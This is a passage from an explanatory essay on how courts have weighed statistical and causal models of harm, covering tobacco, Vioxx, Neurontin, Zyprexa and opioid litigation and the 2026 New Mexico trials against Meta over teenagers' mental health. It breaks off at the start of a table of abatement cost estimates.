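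The judge excluded Harris's testimony, and an appeals court upheld the decision. Judge Arnold (2003), in *Group Health Plan, Inc. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found the question closer than Magnuson had, and described Harris's work as thorough and often well grounded in the science. He wrote that in imagining another world "a certain amount of speculation is necessary, an even greater amount is permissible", but that too much makes the testimony inadmissible. Trial judges have wide discretion to decide how much is too much. The HMOs said that every other court to consider Harris's evidence under *Daubert* had admitted it, so a different judge might well have done the same here.

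Arnold thought another fault was at least as important. The HMOs accused the companies of selling low-tar cigarettes as a healthier choice while knowing they were no safer, because smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. But Harris's model assumed that switching to low-tar cigarettes earlier would have made smoking safer. This contradicted the HMOs' accusation, so the testimony didn't fit their case. They had no other evidence of the amount of damages and lost that claim. The court let them continue to seek an order against the companies' conduct, which didn't require a figure.

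### One insurer or millions of smokers

On the same day in September 2003, another federal appeals court ruled on a verdict for Empire, a New York health insurer. Empire had argued that the tobacco companies' deception raised what it paid for its subscribers' care. After a 44-day trial, a jury awarded it $17.8 million under the state's consumer protection law. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, had allowed Empire to prove both causation and damages with broad statistics, according to a summary in the Tobacco Control Laws database, *Blue Cross and Blue Shield of New Jersey, Inc. v. Philip Morris* (2001).

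The companies said that this was unfair because they couldn't question individual smokers. The appeals court held that aggregate evidence had not violated their right to due process, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield of New Jersey v. Philip Morris USA* (2003) reports. But Judge Parker (2003), in *Blue Cross and Blue Shield of New Jersey, Inc*, rejected a second version of the claim, for which the jury had set damages of $11.8 million. In this version, Empire was enforcing its subscribers' own rights, but it had never identified them, so the companies couldn't raise a defence against any of them.

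Empire still had to show that New York law allowed an insurer to sue over harm it suffered only through its subscribers' illnesses. The appeals court referred that question to New York's highest court, which answered in 2004 that such a claim was too indirect. Empire therefore lost its award for a reason unrelated to the quality of its statistics.

Statistics about a whole population suit a plaintiff like Empire, which paid for the whole population's care, better than they suit the smokers themselves. In the Second Circuit case *McLaughlin v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2008), smokers of "light" cigarettes had brought a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. They sought $800 billion, saying that the companies had led them to believe light cigarettes were healthier than ordinary ones, so they had bought more of them and paid too much.

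Weinstein allowed the case to proceed as a class action in 2006, but the appeals court that had ruled on Empire's verdict reversed him. It held that each smoker had to have relied on the deception, and that general evidence could not prove this. Some people might have bought light cigarettes for the taste or the image. The companies had made much the same claim to everyone, but that did not show why any particular smoker had bought the product.

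The smokers had offered a model to get around this. It assumed that deception raised demand for light cigarettes and therefore their price, so everyone who bought them overpaid, whatever their reasons. The judges could compare this assumption with what happened in 2001, when the National Cancer Institute reported finding no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had made smoking much less harmful. Neither the sales nor the price of light cigarettes changed afterwards. That counts against the model, but not conclusively, since many smokers may never have heard of the report and addicted ones may have kept buying regardless. The court rejected the model as a measure of harm, in a passage quoted by the defence-side blogger Bexis (2008).

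The court also objected to the smokers' plan for fluid recovery, in which a jury would set one total for the class and individuals would later claim shares of it. Suppose a model correctly finds that deception cost a class of 10 million smokers $1 billion, but only the 2.5 million who believed the health claims lost money, at $400 each. If everyone receives an equal share of $100, 7.5 million people are compensated for a loss they never had, and the others get a quarter of what they are owed. *Complex Litigation*, a legal commentary, says the ruling was a setback for such models of economic damages.

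### Why the cost models were believable

Minnesota's model left out many factors that could affect health. An app model with the same omissions would be nearly worthless, mostly because apps have smaller effects than smoking. Wyant and Parente write that simple formulas are often adequate for smoking because it is so strongly linked to diseases such as lung cancer, and those diseases to medical costs.

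In the federal case, the epidemiologist Jonathan Samet, who advised the government's statisticians, presented graphs of heart disease risk. Women's risk generally rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked each day. In one study, women who smoked more than two packs a day had 22 times the risk of non-smokers, which was too high to fit on the graph's scale.

A hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers can hardly explain a ratio like that. If smoking had no effect, the hidden factor would have to be at least 22 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. If 80 per cent of the heavy smokers had it, fewer than 4 per cent of the non-smokers could. Researchers would probably have noticed such a factor. It would also have to become more common as people smoked more cigarettes. In the app survey, by contrast, the risk ratio was only 1.5, and Model B accounted for it with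 a vulnerability that was twice as common among heavy users as among light users.

For most diseases, the risk ratio for an average smoker is well below 22, but tobacco researchers didn't rely on the ratio alone. They had followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers for decades, and they knew that smoke carries cancer-causing chemicals into the lungs. The models used these findings as inputs and didn't have to establish them.

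The link between dose and risk can also help an individual smoker, as in Quebec, where courts turned the doubling test into a minimum number of cigarettes. The usual unit is the pack-year, which means a pack a day for a year. Suppose that each pack-year adds a tenth of a non-smoker's risk of some cancer:

risk ratio = 1 + 0.1 × pack-years

If each pack-year adds a tenth of a non-smoker's risk, the risk doubles at 10 pack-years, for example after half a pack a day for twenty years. If there is also no confounding and the smoker is typical of those studied, the probability that smoking caused the cancer is at least 75 per cent at 30 pack-years. At 9 pack-years it is at least 47 per cent, and a court that requires a doubled risk would reject the claim. If each pack-year added only a twentieth of a non-smoker's risk, the smoker would need 20 pack-years to meet that requirement.

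A similar threshold for a social media feed would need a unit that represents roughly the same exposure for everyone. An hour on a feed isn't such a unit, whereas a pack of cigarettes comes close, even though some smokers inhale more deeply than others.

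## Medicines: trial evidence, marketing models and the opioid cases

A tablet is an even better unit of exposure than a pack of cigarettes, because every tablet of a given strength contains the same dose. Unlike cigarettes and apps, medicines normally have to be tested in randomised trials before companies can sell them, and later trials sometimes reveal harms that the first ones missed. A modeller can then take the size of the effect from a trial and only has to estimate how many people took the drug. Modelling is harder in lawsuits over dishonest marketing, because the trials don't measure how a sales campaign affects doctors.

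### How many heart attacks did Vioxx cause?

Merck withdrew its arthritis painkiller Vioxx in September 2004. In an early trial, patients on a high dose had five times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. That trial had no placebo group, so naproxen might have protected the heart while Vioxx had no effect on it. A later trial randomly assigned 2,586 people to the standard dose of Vioxx or a placebo and followed them for three years. Forty-five people on Vioxx had a heart attack or another cardiovascular event, compared with 25 on the placebo.

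The best-known estimate of the damage in the United States, from 2005, is 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease. It takes no simulation, only multiplication:

extra cases = patient-years on the drug × yearly risk without it × (risk ratio − 1)

American pharmacies dispensed about 106.7 million prescriptions for Vioxx, 17.6 per cent of them for a high dose. If the average prescription lasted 25 days, a length that reproduces the published range, patients took the standard dose for a combined total of about 6.0 million years and the high dose for about 1.3 million. The trials gave risk ratios of 2 for the standard dose and 5 for the high dose. Earlier studies had found 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year among similar patients not taking Vioxx.

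| | At 7.9 per 1,000 | At 12.4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose: 6.0 million × rate × (2 − 1) | 47,400 | 74,400 |
| High dose: 1.3 million × rate × (5 − 1) | 41,100 | 64,500 |
| Total | 88,500 | 138,900 |

The published range accounts only for uncertainty in the background rate. The risk ratios are more uncertain, but the calculation holds them fixed. Because the placebo trial had only 70 events, the true ratio for the standard dose could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.9. That uncertainty alone means the first row's figure of 47,400 cases could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 90,000.

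Observational data gave lower ratios. Among 1.4 million Californians who had taken painkillers of this type, the ratio was 1.23 for people currently on the standard dose of Vioxx and 3.0 for those on the high dose, compared with people who had stopped taking such drugs. With these ratios, the formula gives about 31,000 to 49,000 extra cases. The observational ratios aren't obviously better than the trial ratios, since the high-dose figure depends on only 18 people taking that dose.

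The estimated number of heart attacks could be wrong by a factor of three, but no reasonable choice of inputs brings it close to zero. The trials had already shown that the drug could cause heart attacks, so the multiplication was needed only to estimate how many it caused.

The ratios matter more to a single patient. A ratio of 5 means there is at least an 80 per cent probability that Vioxx caused a typical high-dose patient's heart attack. A ratio of 2, for the standard dose, gives a minimum probability of exactly 50 per cent and just fails a test that requires the risk to more than double.

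### Prescriptions that fraud produced

In 1993 the FDA approved Neurontin as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. Two years later its maker, Parke-Davis, began planning to market it for other conditions. Doctors may prescribe a drug for such "off-label" uses, but companies may not promote them. Pfizer took over the business in 2000. By 2003, Neurontin's sales exceeded $2 billion a year, and Pfizer's team estimated that about a tenth of prescriptions were for approved uses.

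Kaiser, a large health insurer, sued Pfizer for the cost of prescriptions caused by fraudulent marketing. A jury awarded Kaiser $47 million, which became $142 million because racketeering law triples damages. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the award in *In re Neurontin* (1st Cir. 2013).

Kaiser's main expert on causation was Meredith Rosenthal, a health economist at Harvard. She fitted a regression to national data, relating the number of Neurontin prescriptions to what the company spent on sales visits to doctors, advertisements in medical journals and free samples. An economist can use such a relationship to estimate how many prescriptions doctors would have written if the company had spent nothing. If doctors wrote 100 prescriptions and the estimate without marketing is 30, the estimated share caused by marketing is 70 per cent. A second expert, Raymond Hartman, multiplied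 the number of affected prescriptions by how much more Neurontin cost than the drugs doctors would have used instead.

| Off-label use | Share of prescriptions due to fraud (Rosenthal) | Kaiser's loss (Hartman) |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 99.4% | $17.8 million |
| Pain from nerve damage | 70% | $39.8 million |
| Migraine | 27.9% | $1.3 million |
| Doses above 1,800 mg a day | 37.5% | $3.6 million |

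Pfizer's most serious objection was that Rosenthal had left out a time trend, a term that accounts for steady growth from other causes, such as doctors hearing about the drug from colleagues. If spending and prescriptions both rise steadily, a regression without a trend attributes all of their shared growth to the spending. Pfizer's expert, Michael Keeley, reran her analysis with different assumptions and found no statistically significant link between promotion and prescriptions.

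Rosenthal replied that, with data on only one drug, a trend would make promotion appear to have no effect, which contradicts basic economics. An expert rejecting a version of a model because of its result is a little worrying, but she had a point. Companies don't usually pay for marketing that they expect to do nothing, and Pfizer's own documents showed that it believed the campaign had worked. This is good evidence that the effect was above zero, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 99.4 per cent.

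Pfizer also pointed out that the model attributed 85 per cent of Neurontin prescriptions for pain from injuries to fraud, although the jury and the trial judge had found no proof of fraud for that use. The appeals court answered that Kaiser's lawyers had told Rosenthal to assume that all off-label marketing was fraudulent. Her regression measured the marketing's effect, and other evidence had to show which of it was fraudulent. This is fair, but it means that the model compared the real world with one without any off-label marketing, rather than one in which Pfizer marketed the drug honestly.

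Kaiser also had evidence from its own doctors. After some of them attended a May 1999 conference where speakers promoted off-label uses, the number of patients starting Neurontin rose by 62 per cent. When Kaiser later campaigned to reduce the drug's use, new prescriptions fell by about a third while they kept rising elsewhere in the country. That comparison is the closest thing in the case to an experiment, though Pfizer argued that Kaiser mainly wanted to save money. Kaiser could also show that its staff had relied on Pfizer's misleading information when they recommended lifting restrictions on the drug.

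No doctor testified that the fraud had led them to prescribe Neurontin, and several said it had not influenced them. Rosenthal explained that doctors tend to deny such influence, sometimes without realising they were influenced. The First Circuit added that a few uninfluenced doctors would not refute the overall estimate. Even if marketing caused 70 per cent of prescriptions, the doctors who wrote the other 30 per cent could truthfully say it made no difference to them.

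Randomised trials helped Kaiser with the last step. They had repeatedly failed to show that Neurontin worked better than a placebo for the four uses in the table, so the court could treat prescriptions caused by fraud as a loss. If the drug had worked, Kaiser would have received something for its money. Greenwood (2014) noted that the court was one of only a handful to accept a causal chain that runs through thousands of doctors' individual decisions.

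### Why the Zyprexa claim failed

Three years earlier, another appeals court had rejected a similar chain. Unions and insurers accused Eli Lilly of hiding the risks of its antipsychotic Zyprexa, including weight gain and diabetes, and of promoting it for conditions such as dementia. Jack Weinstein, the judge in several of the tobacco cases, let insurers sue together as a class. The Second Circuit's *In re Zyprexa* (2010) reversed his decision.

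Weinstein had accepted the theory that Lilly's deception let it charge too much. Rosenthal, also an expert in this case, estimated the overcharge at $4 billion to $7.7 billion. But Lilly had misled doctors, who rarely consider a drug's price and often don't know it. The price also kept rising after the FDA required a warning about diabetes in 2003, from $292 per prescription that year to $368 in 2006, even as sales fell.

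The other theory was that deception had produced too many prescriptions, as in Kaiser's case. Jeffrey Harris, whose model of honest tobacco companies had failed in Minnesota, assumed that sales would never have risen above their 2006 level if doctors had known the truth. Doctors wrote 11.1 million prescriptions in 2003 and a projected 6.9 million in 2006. On his assumption, 4.2 million of the 2003 prescriptions were "excess". At $292 each, they cost about $1.2 billion.

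That figure assumes the patients would otherwise have taken nothing. In 2003, Zyprexa cost $113 more per prescription than its main competitors. If the patients would have taken one of those instead, the loss falls to about $470 million. If they would have taken a more expensive drug, prescribing Zyprexa saved money. The plaintiffs had no evidence about what doctors would have prescribed instead. The court also noted that some doctors had never believed Lilly's claims, and that an insurer with many elderly members had probably paid for more off-label prescriptions than one with young members.

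The First Circuit gave several reasons for reaching a different result in the Neurontin case. Kaiser was a single insurer claiming for its own excess prescriptions. Its expert had used data on spending and prescriptions from the period of the fraud, whereas Harris had worked backwards from a later fall in sales. Kaiser also had a list of alternative drugs and their prices.

The number of plaintiffs probably mattered more than the quality of the regression. Even a correct total for all insurers doesn't show how much Lilly's deception cost each of them, and the smokers of light cigarettes had the same problem. The Second Circuit left open whether individual insurers could sue over excess prescriptions. In *Sergeants Benevolent Ass'n v. Sanofi-Aventis US* (2015), a case about the antibiotic Ketek, it accepted that a class might be able to prove causation with general evidence, but found that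 these plaintiffs had not offered any that would prove it.

### Opioids: a longer chain

Kaiser's loss came two steps after the marketing, when doctors wrote prescriptions and Kaiser paid for them. American cities and counties that sued opioid companies needed a longer chain, because most of their costs came from addiction and overdoses, and only some of the people affected had received a prescription themselves. Many of these suits went to one federal judge in Ohio, Dan Polster, who prepared the claims of two Ohio counties for trial first. Their experts covered the chain between them:

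| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Marketing increased prescriptions | Rosenthal's analysis of promotion and opioid use; Matthew Perri's study of the companies' marketing and how they measured its success |
| More prescriptions led to more addiction and deaths | Jonathan Gruber's analysis of opioid shipments and deaths; Katherine Keyes's review of dozens of studies |
| Addiction and deaths cost the counties money | David Cutler's analysis of the harm to the counties; Thomas McGuire's estimate of damages |

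In 2019, Polster refused to exclude Rosenthal, Gruber, Cutler or Keyes, and then rejected the companies' request to end the case for lack of evidence on causation. He explained his reasons in the Northern District of Ohio's *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Summary Judgment Motions on Causation* (2019). Field (2019) reports in *Judge Limits Opioid MDL Experts On Compliance, Marketing* that he did restrict other experts, barring testimony about the drug makers' compliance programmes.

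The manufacturers argued that total figures could not connect any one company's conduct to the harm, and that the counties had not identified a single order the manufacturers should have refused to ship. The distributors and pharmacies added that the excess pills might have resulted from good-faith prescribing by doctors the manufacturers had misled, not from suspicious orders a distributor should have stopped.

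Polster left these disputes to a jury. Shipments of prescription opioids had grown by more than 500 per cent between 1997 and 2016, and the counties had evidence that the companies had completely failed to control where the pills went. From this, a jury could infer that each company was a substantial factor in the harm. Under Ohio law, the companies would then have to show how to divide the harm among them. The counties' experts therefore did not have to divide it themselves, which would have been very difficult because the effect of removing one company from a model depends on how much of its business the others would have taken.

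But Polster did not find that the models were right, because a judge deciding such a request has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. The counties settled before a jury could decide whether the models were right. National Opioid Settlement's *Exhibit J Alleged Harms* (2025), part of a later national settlement, lists the expert reports by Cutler, McGuire and another economist, Jeffrey Liebman, among its examples of alleged harms.

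### How doubt multiplies along the chain

Suppose a county's spending on police, foster care and treatment rose by $100 million during the epidemic. Its experts estimate that:

- opioid addiction caused between 30 and 70 per cent of the increase
- excess prescribing caused between 50 and 90 per cent of the addiction
- misleading marketing caused between 40 and 80 per cent of the excess prescribing

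With the middle value for each link, marketing cost the county

$100 million × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = $21 million

The three lowest values give $6 million and the three highest give $50 million, so an uncertainty of about a factor of two in each link becomes a factor of more than eight in the answer.

A Monte Carlo simulation that draws each value independently would give a narrower range, with 95 per cent of results between about $10 million and $38 million, because it rarely draws three low or three high values together. But the values may not be independent. If factory closures led to more prescriptions for pain, more addiction and more public spending, an expert who overlooks the closures will exaggerate all three links.

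The experts' ranges also assume that every link exists. If each of the three links has a 75 per cent chance of being real, and the chances are independent, the whole chain has a 42 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Three claims that each meet the civil standard of proof can therefore fail it when a case needs all of them. Good evidence for one link can't make up for having no evidence for another.

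### The case that came back

Many of the governments also asked for abatement, which means making the companies pay to clean up a public nuisance (a condition that harms the community as a whole). An abatement plan mostly requires forecasting how many people will need treatment and what it will cost, which is easier than working out how much a county would have spent over the past 20 years without the epidemic. A government still has to prove that the defendant helped to create the nuisance. Polster also admitted the abatement experts, including Liebman, McGuire and Keyes, in the Northern District of Ohio's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*. Abatement has since featured in litigation against Meta.

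The city of Huntington and the surrounding county in West Virginia sought a $2.5 billion abatement plan from the three largest American drug distributors. They alleged that the companies had repeatedly shipped more opioids to pharmacies than any legitimate market could need. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question* (2024), a judge heard the case without a jury in 2021 and ruled for the distributors in 2022. JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) reports that the judge found the distributors had acted in good faith.

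The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court, asked West Virginia's highest court whether the state's nuisance law covered such a claim. The state court declined to answer because, without settled facts, any answer "would be advisory", as the law firm Dechert reports. In October 2025, the Fourth Circuit decided in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025) that the law did cover it, set aside the distributors' victory and sent the case back to the trial court.

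That ruling revived the claim but did not establish that the distributors' shipments had caused the epidemic in Huntington. Holland & Knight (2025) summarise a commentary by the litigation lawyer Eric Alexander, who thinks that gaps in the causation evidence may still prevent the city and county from winning. The highest courts of Ohio and Maine have both refused to allow public nuisance claims over prescription opioids. Neither court reached the question of causation, so a better economic model would not have changed the outcome.

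### Simulating the epidemic for policy

Public health researchers have simulated the opioid epidemic to compare policies before anyone adopts them. Qiushi Chen, Jagpreet Chhatwal and colleagues published a model in 2019 that used data up to 2015. It simulated Americans moving between misusing prescription opioids and using illegal ones, and dying of overdoses. The model projected that, if nothing changed, annual opioid overdose deaths would rise from 33,100 in 2015 to 81,700 in 2025 (range 63,600 to 101,700).

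Actual deaths reached about 80,000 as early as 2021, then fell to roughly 55,000 in 2024. The model correctly predicted that deaths would more than double, but not how fast they would rise or that they would later fall. Some of the error is excusable because the projection assumed stable conditions, which illegally made fentanyl quickly changed.

The model's main policy finding was that further reducing the misuse of prescription opioids would prevent only 3 to 5 per cent of the deaths. This finding cannot be tested against the later death figures, because they cover only the policies that were actually in force. The finding also does not clear the drug companies. By 2015, many of the people at risk were already using heroin or fentanyl, so preventing new misuse of pills could do little for them. Finding out whether some of them would have become addicted without the marketing of the 1990s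 would require starting the simulation two decades earlier.

### What drug regulators accept

Rosenthal could use a regression to establish the effect of Neurontin's marketing, but a similar analysis of sales would not have persuaded the FDA that the drug worked. According to the First Circuit, a company seeking approval for a new use must submit two favourable randomised trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug.

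Regulators rely on models more readily once trials have shown that a drug works and the remaining question is the dose. In 2002, for example, the FDA approved Neurontin for the nerve pain that can follow shingles, based on two trials that had tested different doses. A model of how pain relief varied with dose provided supporting evidence that the drug worked across the range. Companies also use simulations to choose doses for children or for patients with weak kidneys, because testing every dose in every group would take too many patients. These simulations can draw on measurements of how the body absorbs and removes the drug.

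ICH M15, the international guideline on such models, takes much the same approach as the FDA's framework for medical devices, so a simulation that estimates the effect of a dose between two tested doses needs less supporting evidence than one that replaces a trial.

Models can also help regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than older painkillers but more heart attacks, and a model could estimate both effects for 1,000 patients of a given age and medical history. If trials or careful studies of patients had measured each effect, the estimates would show which patients might benefit overall from taking the drug. Someone would still have to decide how many stomach bleeds are as bad as one heart attack.

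## Social media: modelled harm in the trials of 2025 and 2026

Regulators don't require companies to test new feeds in randomised trials, and an hour on a feed is not a fixed dose. Experts in the social media cases therefore couldn't take a risk ratio from a trial of the product and multiply it, as researchers did for Vioxx. Several cases against Meta went to trial in 2026, and New Mexico's is the most informative about modelled harm. The judge accepted an expert's estimate of how many children would have been well without social media, and explained in writing how he used it.

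### How a jury counted 75,000 violations

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the case into two trials. In the first, which ended in March 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to young people. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each violation of the state's Unfair Practices Act, so the jurors also had to count the violations. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told them to count people under 18 in the state who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

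That is a but-for question, which compares what happened with what would have happened if Meta had given honest warnings. Jeffrey Harris tried to estimate much the same thing for cigarettes, and a judge excluded his figures as too speculative. But jurors don't have to show how they reach a number. The jury in this case chose 75,000, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty.

*One in three teens 'experienced problematic use' of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026) reports that the state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 208,700 monthly users under 18. If those were all separate people, the jury in effect decided that 36 per cent of them would have stayed away. Two other figures from the trial are close to the jury's figure. One in three of 208,700 is about 70,000, and a witness for the state, Jennifer O'Brien, estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse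 involving technology in 2023. The jurors may have had one of these in mind, but both count children who had problems. A warning might have put off some children who would never have had problems, and failed to put off many who did.

Even the number of users is doubtful. Meta's internal data showed 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, but the state has only about 150,000 people of that age. The figure probably includes second accounts, visitors and people who gave a false age. With a penalty of $5,000 per violation, an error in the count changes the total penalty proportionally.

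### What Ward estimated

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second trial, in May, without a jury. He had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and, if so, how the company should abate it. Zachary Ward, who teaches health decision science at Harvard, provided the main estimates of harm. He used the state's 2023 survey of middle and high school pupils, adjusted for the confounders recorded in it, and reviewed the medical literature, giving priority to studies with strong designs.

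KANW's *New Mexico Department of Justice rests case in second phase* (2026) quotes Ward's description of one result. "When I remove social media exposure", he told the court, girls' risk of disordered eating falls substantially. So he compared the real New Mexico with one in which nobody used social media. Biedscheid called the results statistical measurements, never a simulation, and did not set out the formula. Ward did use the term "attributable fraction", which analysts usually calculate like this:

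attributable fraction = (observed risk − risk with the exposure removed) / observed risk

The survey gives the observed risk directly. To estimate the risk if no pupil used social media, an analyst can fit a regression that predicts each pupil's risk from her social media use and background, set everyone's use to zero, and average the predictions. This is the g-formula for a single point in time, so it works only if the survey recorded every important confounder.

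Ward's overall result was that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. They made up 21 per cent of everyone that age with a concern. Together, the two figures imply that about 48 per cent of the age group had at least one. The table below gives his other results. Its last column converts each percentage into a ratio by dividing the observed risk by the risk without social media.

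| Concern | Share due to social media | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% | 1.35 |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% | 1.25 |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% | 1.18 |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% | 1.28 |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% | 1.67 |

Biedscheid quoted all of these percentages without a range. Even if they are exactly right, none would be enough on its own for a child who had to show that social media probably caused her illness. The closest is Ward's figure of 45 per cent for girls with disordered eating. Whether a girl who used social media would pass a doubling test depends on how many other girls used it. She would fail if 95 per cent of all girls did, because the risk ratio between users and non-users would be about 1.86, but she would just pass if 80 per cent did, because the ratio would be about 2.02. The state did not have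 to meet this threshold because it was suing on behalf of its whole population.

Ward's wording also assumes that social media never protects anyone. He said that 26 per cent of young people with symptoms of depression "would not have had those symptoms but for social media exposure". But Biedscheid found that social media helps some people, including members of marginalised groups who lack a safe community offline. If it keeps a few of them from becoming depressed, and Ward dealt with the confounding, then the number of people it makes depressed must be higher than his net figure.

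### Correlation or cause

Meta's main witness against Ward was Justin McCrary, an economist who teaches law at Columbia University. His central complaint was that Ward's findings were correlations and did not show causation (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026, *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*).

The question of whether Model A or Model B is right also arises for social media. Among New Mexico's high school students in 2023, those who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely than the rest to have symptoms of depression. Model B can reproduce that gap without any effect of social media. A gap of about this size would appear if 60 per cent of vulnerable students and 10 per cent of the others had symptoms, and vulnerable students made up 34 per cent of the frequent users and 20 per cent of everyone else.

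Ward's adjustments would have removed the part of such a difference that the survey could detect. Biedscheid himself listed abuse, neglect, neighbourhood violence and poorly resourced areas as reasons young New Mexicans are at particular risk. A questionnaire can cover some such factors, but a 12-year-old may not know, for example, that her mother had depression. A survey taken once also can't show whether the scrolling or the low mood came first.

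The comparison of hourly users with the rest also raises a question about Ward's baseline. Hourly users had a 17 per cent higher risk of anxiety. Even if every student had been an hourly user, reducing their risk to the lower level would have removed at most 15 per cent of cases (0.17/1.17), but Ward attributed 20 per cent to social media. Some of the difference may come from his adjustments and from middle school pupils, whom the comparison left out. To account for the rest, lighter users would also have to be less anxious without any social media. That effect is the hardest to estimate, because up to 95 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 use some platform and the few who don't may be unusual.

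Biedscheid dealt with McCrary's criticism in two sentences. He found Ward's analysis reasonable and consistent with the other evidence, and said McCrary's presentation of the data was incomplete and less thorough than Ward's. He didn't say which data McCrary had left out or discuss any particular confounder.

The other evidence helps show whether social media can cause harm at all. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments became less lonely and depressed when they cut down or stopped. Unlike a single survey, these studies address which came first, but they don't confirm the figure of 21 per cent. If some 30 per cent of pupils have symptoms and moods follow a bell curve, Ward's depression figure would require removing social media to improve everyone's mood by about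 a quarter of a standard deviation. That is roughly four to six times the average effect in the deactivation trials, though those trials tested adults who left a single platform for a few weeks.

Some figures from other witnesses look like independent support but do not establish that social media caused the harm. Kimothi Cain, a psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico, said that screening at her clinic had found social media playing a significant role in the conditions of about 30 per cent of the children. But social media can play a significant role in a condition that the child would have had anyway.

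The state's trends provide a rough check on Ward's 26 per cent. Persistent sadness among high school students was 16 per cent more common in 2023 than in 2013, so about 14 per cent of the 2023 cases were beyond what the 2013 rate would have produced. Major depressive episodes more than doubled over a similar period, so the equivalent share for them is more than half. Ward's figure lies between the two, which is mildly reassuring. But many teenagers already used social media in 2013 and a lot else changed in those ten years, so the check would not reveal an error of ten percentage points.

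Meta had another explanation for the trends, which was wider access to mental health care. *Social Media Not Proven To Harm Mental Health, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that Meta's statistics expert said the state's key witness on the subject had ignored this and other factors. Wider access can increase diagnoses without an increase in illness. This would explain a rise over time better than it would explain Ward's comparison within one year, unless heavy users also had easier access to care.

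Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found this approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had considered the evidence as a whole. He was right that a civil claimant doesn't need definitive proof. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients. That is an odd criticism, since Ward's estimates didn't come from treating patients either.

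### Liability without the percentages

The estimates were not essential. In paragraph 96 of his decision, Biedscheid wrote that even setting aside the evidence that certain percentages of teenagers would otherwise have been well, Meta's practices would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep among them. The practices he meant were features that keep people on the platform, such as those that display popularity and encourage use at all hours.

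His evidence for this came from people and documents rather than a model. An internal Meta presentation from 2020 said that teenagers' immature brains made them vulnerable to novelty and reward. Another, from 2022, reported that 7.4 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week were on it at times when most people are asleep. Head teachers described pupils who could not put their phones down, and two advisories from the US Surgeon General warned about features such as autoplay.

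The causal claim in paragraph 96 is much more modest than Ward's, although a sceptic could say that it has the same weakness as his analysis and lacks his adjustments. To prove a public nuisance under New Mexico law, the state had to show that Meta's conduct contributed substantially to an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. If social media caused 10 per cent of depression instead of 26, that might still be enough. The judge could therefore accept that social media did widespread harm without relying on anyone's estimate of how much.

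### From all social media to one company

Ward's figures cover social media as a whole, but Meta was the only defendant. In 2024, half of American teenagers used Instagram every day and 20 per cent used Facebook, while 73 per cent used YouTube and 57 per cent used TikTok. The state's representative named Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit and Discord among the companies that had contributed to the harm. Biedscheid was uneasy about this at the end of the trial and said, "So much of what I've heard is about the entire industry" (Prokop, 2026, *Judge asks New Mexico, Meta to be 'pragmatic' as bench trial ends*).

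A model could have estimated Meta's part by removing only Facebook and Instagram and letting teenagers move to other apps. Many would have moved, as the people who left Instagram in the deactivation trials did. When choosing remedies, Biedscheid refused to order strict age checks at sign-up, partly because they too would push users onto platforms that were not in the case. If users would switch so readily, closing Instagram alone might prevent few of the cases in Ward's estimate.

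He avoided the problem by not requiring a but-for comparison for Meta alone. Following *People v. ConAgra*, a California case about lead paint, he held that a company can be liable for a nuisance it was a substantial factor in creating, and that its share of the harm is not a question of causation. Such a rule makes sense because otherwise the makers of several similar apps could each escape liability by blaming the others. For evidence that Meta in particular was a substantial factor, he relied on Twenge's opinion and on school officials, who said that Instagram caused them more trouble than other platforms.

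Ward's comparison was also broader than the wrong that the judge found. Meta's lawyers had likened the company to a factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the analogy, treating the platforms as the factory and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. On that view, the right baseline is Instagram without its harmful features. Ward's baseline removed Instagram entirely, along with every other company's social media platforms.

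Separating the effects of a platform's features from those of its content would be even harder. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Biedscheid held that it did not protect Meta here, because the state was suing over the design of the platforms. But a teenager who doesn't use social media avoids both the infinite scroll, which is part of the design, and her classmates' insulting posts, which are content. Ward's 20 per cent for anxiety includes the effects of both, and the judgment does not divide it between them.

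The remedies were narrower still. Meta must stop sending most notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes by default, and limit their use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month. That limit averages about three hours a day, so it affects only the heavier users. The judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithm, because doing so might violate Section 230 or the constitutional protection of free speech, and could put Meta at a disadvantage to its rivals. None of the percentages show how many children these particular changes would help.

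### From harm to a sum of money

The parties' estimates of what it would cost to abate the nuisance differed by a factor of more than 100:

| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
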